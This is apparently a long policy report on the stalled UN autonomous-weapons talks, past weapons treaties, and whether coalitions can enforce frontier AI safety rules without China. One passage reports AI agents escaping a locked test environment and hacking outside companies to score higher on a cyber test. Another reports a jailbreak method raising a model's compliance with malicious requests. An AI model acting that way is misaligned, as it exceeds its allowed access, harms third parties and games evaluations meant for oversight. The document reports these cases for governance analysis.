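Russia could have agreed to negotiate a treaty and still rejected the finished text. It probably refused the word "negotiate" because it hoped to avoid rejecting a treaty publicly in 2028, when the experts are due to report back.

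A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters accepted the weaker text because they feared leaving with nothing. The experts' mandate was about to run out, and without a new one the talks in the CCW would have ended. This threat swayed the supporters because they had no other negotiations to turn to. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but said one could also see the glass as half empty.

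### Where the main states stood

About 100 states wanted binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Only 70 had offered to negotiate on the experts' text, perhaps because some states disliked it or preferred to wait.

*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month earlier. But diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates were looking for a compromise, whereas Russia was filibustering. The Americans also said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

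Bot Mutiny reports that China was among the states that said they supported a new protocol or would accept one. This may mean less than it seems to, because China has defined the weapons in question narrowly. In a 2018 position paper, it described the weapons it wanted to address as lethal, wholly free of human intervention, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban limited to such weapons would barely restrict them.

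Press accounts of the European position differ slightly. The Guardian listed the United Kingdom, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. According to Politico, France asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany asked for an "international instrument". In both accounts, France and Germany, the EU's largest members, were less ambitious than Ireland, Austria and Belgium. The UK, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, all American allies, also resisted binding rules, and Russia's veto meant they did not have to block the text themselves.

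### Votes in the General Assembly

No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly. Its disarmament committee, the First Committee, votes on an autonomous weapons resolution each autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. All UN members can vote in both.

The committee vote totals below come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* and three Stop Killer Robots notices, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly totals come from a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, Human Rights Watch (2024) and the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

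| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | No result reported by 5 December |

The United States voted for the autonomous weapons resolution in 2023 and 2024 and against it in 2025. That year it also joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in opposing a wider resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Russia has voted against the autonomous weapons resolution from the start. In 2023 its delegate said the text sought to undermine the CCW, according to a UN press release in Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

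So far the resolutions have put pressure on the CCW without replacing it. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The next one set up talks in New York open to all states, including those outside the CCW, and the 2025 resolution called on the CCW to finish its text "with a view to future negotiations". A government can support all of this and still oppose negotiating elsewhere, so the 163 votes in 2026 don't mean that 163 states are ready to negotiate outside the CCW.

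Campaigners are pressing governments to negotiate the blocked rules in another forum. Just before the Geneva conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Løvold concluded after the conference that states would have to seek rules elsewhere. As of 5 December, no government appeared to have offered to host negotiations.

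The General Assembly could call a negotiating conference, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States could attend and argue, but other states could outvote them. Alternatively, one government could invite the states that already accept the goal to negotiate. This second method needs fewer supporters at the start. Norway launched the cluster munitions talks in 2007 with a declaration that only 46 governments backed, while 70 were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons in August 2026.

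### Four cases in which states went elsewhere

Governments have overcome blocked decisions on weapons several times since the 1990s. In three of the four cases below they adopted a treaty, and in the fourth they gave an existing organisation a new power.

| Case | What failed first | Where states went | Result | Major states outside or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmines | CCW members agreed only limited restrictions in May 1996 | Canadian-led process, with final talks in Oslo | Text adopted 18 September 1997; 122 states signed that December | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
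| Cluster munitions | CCW members refused to open treaty talks in November 2006 | Norwegian-led process, with final talks in Dublin | 107 states adopted the text on 30 May 2008 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
| Arms trade | Iran, North Korea and Syria objected on 28 March 2013 | UN General Assembly | Adopted 154–3, with 23 abstentions, on 2 April 2013 | Russia, China and India abstained |
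| Blame for chemical attacks | Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation in late 2017 | Members' conference of the chemical weapons organisation | Adopted 82–24 on 27 June 2018 | Russia, China, India, Iran |

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a landmine ban. At the final talks in Oslo, delegates could settle disputes by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and a long transition period. Under a consensus rule, the other governments would have had to grant these requests or end the talks without a treaty. Instead they refused and adopted a ban without exceptions, which the United States, the strongest military power, did not sign.

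The cluster munitions treaty took 15 months to negotiate, from the Oslo declaration in February 2007 to the final text in Dublin. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, cites this timeline in rejecting the American proposal for five more years of talks on autonomous weapons. The United States did not attend the Dublin talks but influenced the result through its NATO allies, who secured a clause that lets them keep fighting alongside American forces that might use cluster munitions.

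The Arms Trade Treaty, which requires governments to assess the risk of serious abuses before they approve arms exports, lost much less by moving to another forum. Negotiators had spent years adjusting the text so that everyone could accept it, and it already met most American demands. Five days after three states blocked it, the General Assembly adopted the same text, with the United States voting in favour. The United States signed the treaty that September but has never ratified it. This method suits a text that nearly every important state accepts. It would be less useful for autonomous weapons, because the states that oppose rules are among the leading developers.

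In the chemical weapons case, states used an existing treaty body instead of negotiating a new treaty. Until late 2017, a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigated who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. After Russia ended the team's work with its Security Council veto, Britain asked the OPCW's members to let the organisation's inspectors assign blame. The OPCW's founding treaty allows decisions by two-thirds of the members present and voting if they can't reach consensus, and Britain's proposal passed with 77%.

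The inspectors later held the Syrian air force responsible for several attacks, and in 2021 the members voted to suspend Syria's voting rights. Russia rejected the findings, but it is still a member and the ban on chemical weapons still binds it. In that respect, the vote did less harm than leaving for a new treaty would have. But it damaged cooperation inside the organisation, whose members failed to agree on a final document at their review conferences in 2018 and 2023.

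CCW members cannot copy this method, because their practice allows no vote when consensus fails, and they would need everyone's agreement to change that. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement".

### Did the treaties change states outside them?

The landmine treaty has the longest record. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, and about a dozen still make them or reserve the right to, according to Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by the campaign for the ban. Open trade in the mines has almost stopped. The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States never joined, but it has not laid anti-personnel mines in any significant number since the 1991 Gulf War.

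In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty influenced states that had rejected it. American governments, for example, repeatedly had to justify their mines against a standard they had never accepted. But Congress had already stopped American mine exports in 1992, and American forces had other weapons that could serve many of the same purposes. The treaty may have reinforced a restraint that was already easy for the United States to accept.

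The restraint weakened when a large war began. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine since 2022, and in November 2024 the United States approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, but exceeded 6,000 in 2024. These counts are only a rough guide to the treaty's effect, because they include casualties from homemade mines laid by armed groups, and because clearance work explains part of the earlier fall.

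Cluster munitions followed a similar course. The last American manufacturer, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate. The next year the Pentagon dropped its plan to phase out older types, and in July 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which had joined the treaty, have both used them in the war. There are no confirmed reports of new use by a member state, so the treaty seems to have restrained its members much more than other states.

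States that join a weapons treaty can later leave it. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to withdraw from the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and gave the Russian threat as their reason. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state at war complete a withdrawal.

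Only five of the treaty's more than 160 members withdrew, but they were the ones that most expected to fight Russia, so the ban lost much of its military significance in northern Europe. Russia's conduct persuaded these neighbours to allow themselves mines again, and the treaty had not led Russia to give up its own.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could face this problem sooner. Radio jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that finds its own target can continue the attack. An army that gave up this ability while its enemy kept it could lose drones in large numbers. Compliance would also be harder to check than with mines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but the same drone might attack with or without an operator's approval, depending on its software settings.

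### The case for consensus and the reply

Defenders of consensus argue that a rule protects civilians only if the states most likely to use the weapon accept it. The 1996 CCW protocol on mines is weaker than the Ottawa treaty, but it binds the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. In 1995, CCW members also agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, and all five states later accepted the ban. By contrast, 122 states voted to adopt the 2017 nuclear weapons ban, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

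On this view, a treaty among Austria, Panama and New Zealand would cover very few autonomous weapons. It might also make matters worse if Russia and the United States stopped discussing the subject once their critics had left the consensus talks. Both countries attend partly because the consensus rule lets them block any decision they oppose.

The laser ban is a limited precedent for autonomous weapons, however, because armed forces had little invested in blinding lasers. Several are already using weapons with some autonomy and spending heavily on better ones, so they have more to lose from a ban with each year that talks continue.

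Supporters of voting also point to how little consensus has produced since the 1990s. CCW members agreed a protocol on clearing explosive remnants of war in 2003, but they have not banned or restricted another type of weapon since 1996. The Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body that also needs consensus, has not completed a treaty in that time. Its members agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons but have still not started serious talks. CCW members will have discussed autonomous weapons for 14 years when the experts report in 2028, and the new mandate does not prevent another extension.

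Some states that initially stay outside a treaty also join later. China abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and joined it in 2020. The United States had announced in 2019 that it would not ratify the treaty, so China may have joined partly to look like the more responsible power. Whatever its motives, China could join because the treaty already existed. A treaty can also affect outsiders through trade. If major suppliers of drone parts banned exports for prohibited weapons, a state outside the treaty would have to find other sources. That would require suppliers such as Germany, Japan and South Korea to join, but all three resisted binding rules in Geneva.

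Governments can use more than one forum. Most members of the landmine treaty also stayed in the CCW, so a strict rule among many states has existed alongside a weaker one that includes the major powers. But the two can conflict. In November 2011 the United States promoted a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, which made up a large part of its own stocks. About 50 states, most of them supporters of the 2008 treaty, objected because the protocol would have implicitly approved newer types. It failed for lack of consensus. Supporters of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons could have to decide in 2028 whether to oppose a weak text, if the CCW experts return with one that Russia and the United States would both accept.

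## Can frontier AI safety rules work without the rival?

Safety rules for frontier AI would mostly restrain companies, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrain armed forces. A government can impose safety rules on companies in its own territory without asking China or Russia. But a rival's developers would remain a danger to everyone, and they could overtake the coalition's developers, who would have to spend time complying.

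### What members would require of their developers

Calls for stricter rules grew in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September the legislators who sponsored three American state laws on frontier AI called such behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). In November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

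Existing laws and Amodei's outline cover much the same duties.

| Duty | What a developer has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Work out what harm a model could do | Amodei would include models used only inside the company |
| Outside testing | Let independent experts look for dangerous abilities | Amodei would let the government block a release or a training run |
| Incident reports | Tell the authorities about serious failures | California allows 15 days, New York 72 hours |
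| Security for model weights | Protect the files against theft | EU law requires this for models that pose systemic risk |
| Limits on pace | Slow the work that makes models more capable | Amodei proposes a waiting period after each major new model |

Companies had already promised some of this voluntarily. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, which evaluates AI models. The Chinese company Zhipu AI was among the signatories. METR counted twelve companies that had published a safety policy, none of them Chinese.

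Limits on pace are the newest and most disputed duty. A government could cap the computing power that developers use for training, but Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a cap. Parekh (2026) reports in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei suggested a computing limit in September and now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. Under that approach, an agency could stop a model that crossed a threshold without matching safeguards.

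The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model for such work. Parekh reports that Anthropic has started with 14 days and is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

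The American think tank IFP proposes slowing only the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. When a company crossed a set threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or to applications of existing models. Under this plan, AI might still advance much faster than it does today.

### Certifying whole countries

One way to spread such rules is to tie trade to them. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would work roughly as follows:

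1. Member states agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. Each member writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own developers.
3. The organisation examines how well the country regulates, without licensing individual companies or projects, and decides whether to certify it.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries.
5. Members can also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

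The last two steps could themselves be conditions of certification, so that a country could not enjoy the benefits while trading freely with outsiders.

Aviation already works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates how well foreign governments oversee their airlines. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. The agency restored the rating in September 2023, after Mexico had changed its law.

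Trager and colleagues also draw on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. That precedent is less encouraging because the task force decides by consensus. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but Ukraine then repeatedly asked it to blacklist Russia, without success. Under the same rule, any member of an AI organisation could protect an uncertified ally.

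Mexico depends heavily on the American market. China would be a much harder case. AI now contributes to so many products that a strict ban could cover a large share of Chinese exports, which would hurt importing countries too. Customs officers would also struggle to find out which AI model was used to design a car.

Chips are easier to identify at a border, but the United States already denies China most of the best ones for strategic reasons, so it has less left to withhold. China would have a reason to seek certification if doing so restored its access to these chips, but the governments most determined to keep them from China would then have to promise to allow their sale.

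*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which developers above a computing threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

Some of the earlier plans reviewed there are stricter. Two would move all training above 10²³ or 10²⁴ computing operations to a joint international laboratory, and one would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Leading developers had passed all three limits by 2025. A coalition that adopted these limits now would have to give up AI capabilities its companies already sell, while a country outside the coalition kept its own.

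### Commitments that depend on others joining

A government that fears falling behind can promise to slow down on the condition that others do too. It would say which limits it accepts and which other states must accept them. The limits would take effect once those states had joined and would lapse if an essential one left.

According to an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic has described a pause in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, subject to verification. Both the United States and China would have to take part. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors without achieving its safety aims.

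Requiring particular states to ratify a treaty before it takes effect protects cautious states, but it can restore the rival's veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

Negotiators can reduce this risk by requiring ratification from states that account for a set share of the activity, instead of from named states. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised ones responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. This rule let the protocol take effect without the United States but made Russia's ratification essential.

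An AI agreement could require its members to hold a minimum share of the world's AI chips, such as 75%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of them. A coalition could then meet the condition without China but not without the United States. Meeting it would be little evidence of safety, however, if the remaining 20% of chips were enough to build a dangerous model.

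*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) avoids the difficulty by making China a founder. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and each would check compliance independently. The plan gives a coalition no guidance on what to do if China refuses.

### An agreement among middle powers

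Other countries may not want to wait for Washington and Beijing. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a binding agreement that does not assume either superpower will cooperate at the start. Members would renounce superintelligence themselves and use trade restrictions to press others to do the same. As more countries joined, staying out would become more expensive.

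Some possible members have leverage. The Netherlands makes lithography machines, and South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. The two countries could withhold these goods from suppliers of American AI companies as well as from China. But the Dutch government, already reluctant to lose sales to China, would lose far more by cutting off the factories that make chips for American companies. Most of these countries also depend on the United States for their security.

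To work without the rival, frontier AI safety rules would first need common definitions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the twenty governments regulate similar subjects in very different ways. Only the EU and South Korea pair their definition of a covered model with a numerical threshold. The EU's is 10²⁵ training operations and South Korea's is 10²⁶, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would exceed the EU's threshold but not South Korea's.

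A less ambitious agreement could set shared conditions for selling AI models in the members' markets. The EU already applies its rules to foreign developers that offer models there, including American and Chinese ones. This approach gives a group of middle powers some influence without needing approval from Washington or Beijing, but a developer can avoid the rules by keeping its most capable model for internal use or for its own government.

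### The bodies that already exist

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

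The network's members have tested models together. The first exercise, in 2024, used one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the results. A second covered several languages. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. This work would help a coalition, whose members must agree on what a test result means before they can enforce a common threshold. But the network cannot order a developer to do anything. China and Russia are outside it, and China set up its own counterpart in 2025.

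The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding AI convention for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. More than a dozen states signed it in its first year, but none ratified it.

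Russia could not block the Council of Europe's AI convention because the Council had expelled it in 2022. China did not take part in the negotiations and could join later only if all the parties agreed. But the convention would do little about the accidents that worry Amodei. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use.

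Many smaller countries are also absent from both bodies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks on the scale Amodei describes need governance beyond one coalition. It proposes that the UN General Assembly start talks on verifying frontier AI and that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks take a central part in setting standards. The Assembly could start such talks over a rival's objection, but a resolution would not give inspectors access to anyone's data centres.

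### Would members who slow down lose to China?

The standard objection to a safety coalition is that its members would give up their lead and gain little safety in return. Axios compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slow down. A coalition of democracies could resolve this dilemma among its own companies but would still face it with China.

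The July letter from AI workers, "Pacing the Frontier", accepts much of this reasoning. It argues that no company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. By the day after publication, more than 1,200 employees of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

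In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Their request does not mention China or a method of verification. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they are asking for preparation, not a slowdown now. IFP finds that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims, but still considers some preparation worthwhile.

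Amodei is more explicit about China. In Part 2 he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

For verification, he relies mainly on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that preceded Part 2, calls this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and acknowledges that checking authoritarian governments would be difficult. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. These evaluators might reassure the American public, and perhaps Beijing, about American companies, but they could not report on a Chinese laboratory.

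#### How much time a lead buys

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) says the September essay argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If the lead is 210 days and each day of waiting shortens it by a day, Anthropic's 14-day wait per model would let the lead last through 15 new models. A 90-day wait would use it up during the third.

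The real loss is probably smaller, because a company can keep working on other things during the wait and its rivals advance more slowly when they have less new work to copy. Members would also benefit somewhat even if they eventually lost the lead, because a serious accident at home would be less likely in the meantime. But the estimate of seven months comes from public models, and neither side knows exactly what the other has kept private.

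Bauschard also asks how the lead should be measured. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories or makes more drones. A coalition that treats every public benchmark as a test of national survival will rarely feel able to slow down.

#### Using chip controls to extend it

Amodei proposes lengthening the democracies' lead over China. He expects restrictions on China to widen it significantly over the next three to five years, as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He supports the three chip bills attached to the US defence bill, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Anthropic already describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. If China has far fewer chips, American companies can spend more time on safety without falling behind.

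This is the strongest of the replies, but it works only if members use the extra time for safety. They could instead use it to extend their lead, and their companies would have commercial reasons to press for that. Timing is also a problem, because controls on chipmaking machines take years to reduce China's computing power, while a waiting period would start delaying American companies immediately.

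Chip controls may also make it harder to win China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that Amodei contradicts himself by seeking both cooperation and restrictions. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and might tempt it to act while it still could. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

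*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) questions the value of winning a race to superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive power, the race also raises the risk of war between the great powers and of losing control of the technology. A state that believed this would have reason to slow down even with a small lead, but only if it expected its rival to do the same.

#### Sharing safety methods

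Members could also make the outsider's work safer even if it never signs. In the earlier example of five developers, most of the remaining danger came from the one outsider. If the other four published better ways to test models or to notice when an agent escapes its controls, the outsider could copy them. Amodei hopes for something similar within the industry, where he expects published safety methods to spread from one company to others.

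A rival would most readily adopt methods that also make its products more reliable, and it has much less reason to copy a 90-day wait. Some safety research also helps developers build more capable models, and detailed results from tests for biological or cyber risks could help attackers, so members would have to decide case by case what to publish.

### What members can verify without China's consent

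Verification supports several of these replies, because members need to know how large their lead is and whether China is using the time they give it. They can gather some of the evidence without China's permission.

| Question about China | Evidence without consent | What access would add |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips does it have? | Estimates from sales, factory output and smuggling cases | Counts at declared sites |
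| Where are its largest data centres? | Satellite images, power lines and cooling equipment | Confirmation of what each building contains |
| What are the chips computing? | Very little, apart from leaks and spying | Monitoring of chips or network traffic |
| How safe are its released models? | Direct tests by members' institutes | Details of how developers trained them |
| How capable are its unreleased models? | Leaks and intelligence reports | Tests by outside experts |
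| Do its developers follow safety rules? | Public statements and known incidents | Evaluators inside the companies |

The fourth question is unusually easy to answer because Chinese companies tend to publish their model weights. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It did not need DeepSeek's cooperation to run them. When testers used a common method for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, members would lose much of this evidence.

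The third question matters most for a limit on pace. A large data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also spread work over smaller sites that attract less attention. Even an accurate count of the developer's chips would not reveal how capable its next model would be, because better algorithms achieve more with the same chips.

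IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing power unilaterally. It also recommends that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre to test methods that need the owner's cooperation. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology could let both countries slow down without trusting each other.

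Members can use the second kind of technology among themselves without waiting for China. Finke describes proposals in which signatories jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can stop development by withholding its key. This would deter cheating within a coalition, but it would also let every key holder veto the others' work. An AI company would have good reason to fear that a foreign government would misuse that veto.

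China may want some of these checks more than the coalition does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war because it fears what comes next. The two governments avoid war by agreeing to monitoring that applies mostly to the United States, where most of the chips are. A coalition that had already opened its own data centres to outside evaluators could offer such monitoring much sooner.

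## How do excluded states respond, and what can be agreed with them?

China has no vote on the technology controls that the United States and its allies adopt, but it can make those controls more costly. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of minerals that foreign manufacturers need, and it has promoted an international AI organisation of its own. Official talks on AI between China and the United States in 2026 have produced a few modest promises, some of which appear only in American leaders' remarks to the press.

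### China's export controls

China dominates the refining of several materials that other countries' industries depend on. They include gallium and germanium, which are used in some chips and infrared equipment, and rare earths, metals needed for the strong magnets in electric motors. A 2020 law lets the Chinese government require export licences on national security grounds.

Much of the Chinese system resembles the American one. According to SIPRI, China keeps a register, like the US Entity List, of foreign firms it can bar from trade, and a watch list of firms that fail to cooperate with its checks. It also applies its controls outside its borders, so a company in a third country may need Chinese permission to resell goods that contain Chinese dual-use items. Only the United States had done this before, and China had strongly criticised the practice.

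| Date | Chinese measure | What it followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chip technology |
| December 2024 | Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | New American chip controls the day before |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | American tariffs |
| October 2025 | Extraterritorial controls on some critical materials | American tariffs and a wider Entity List rule |
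| January 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports to Japanese military users | The Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan |
| April 2026 | Seven EU entities added to the control list | Arms sales to Taiwan, according to China; EU sanctions the day before |

Only the measures of 2023 and 2024 were clearly responses to technology controls. Japan had restricted chipmaking equipment since 2023, but China imposed its harshest measures on Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke about a possible conflict over Taiwan. It also put 20 Japanese companies on its control list and another 20 on its watch list. China's reasons for the EU listings are less clear. The EU had just sanctioned Chinese firms for supplying Russia's arms industry, so China may have had two grievances but stated only one. Allies that dropped their chip controls would therefore still face Chinese restrictions over other disputes.

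China says its export controls protect its national security and meet its non-proliferation obligations. Its commerce ministry said the restrictions on Japan were meant to curb "remilitarization". SIPRI points out that the controls go well beyond the lists of the four multilateral regimes and cover materials that most governments don't consider dual-use.

The economic damage was clearest in 2025. In May, a month after the rare earth licences began, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for about a week. European importers surveyed that year complained of slow approvals and unclear procedures, and some objected to demands for product images and photographs of production lines. SIPRI notes that China now knows in much more detail which foreign companies rely on its products, which would help it target later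 restrictions.

China began granting general licences for rare earths at the end of 2025, and some European companies received them, but shortages continued. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that after the September 2026 summit in Washington, the White House said the two governments were still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels".

Such controls can hurt individual companies even when the estimated loss to the whole economy is small. The US Geological Survey calculated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cost the United States about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01% of its annual output. But a car maker can lose a week's production because it can't get a cheap magnet, and its managers will complain to their government long before the loss shows up in national statistics.

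China's advantage in rare earths may shrink as buyers look for other suppliers, just as export controls on chips encourage China to make its own. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new refineries and magnet factories take years to build, so China can probably keep using its rare earth controls for some time.

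### China's alternative organisation

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. China wanted the body to promote practical cooperation, help developing countries and coordinate rules and standards. China presents its approach as open to everyone, in contrast to the American-led Pax Silica, which Chinese state media call an exclusive circle. In October 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should work together to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

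China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). The partnerships suggest where such an organisation would find support, but they don't mean the 28 governments have accepted common limits on AI.

China can offer these countries models at little cost because its companies publish so many of them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes open-source AI as part of Beijing's effort to win over the rest of the world. Xi also promised $20 million for cooperation among members of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, including on digital technology (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Large data centres each cost far more than that, and American companies still design the best chips for them.

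Governments courted by both sides have often avoided choosing between them. India and the United Arab Emirates signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. Both also belong to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. In 2025, BRICS leaders called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Neither the declaration nor the BRICS statement requires much of the governments that endorse it, so a government can support both.

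Excluded states have had to choose between American and Chinese technology more often when they wanted American chips. G42, the leading AI company in the Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and the government withdrew the statement within about a day. Two months later Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips. Access to scarce hardware seems to have influenced these decisions more than any declaration about AI governance.

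### What the United Nations can decide

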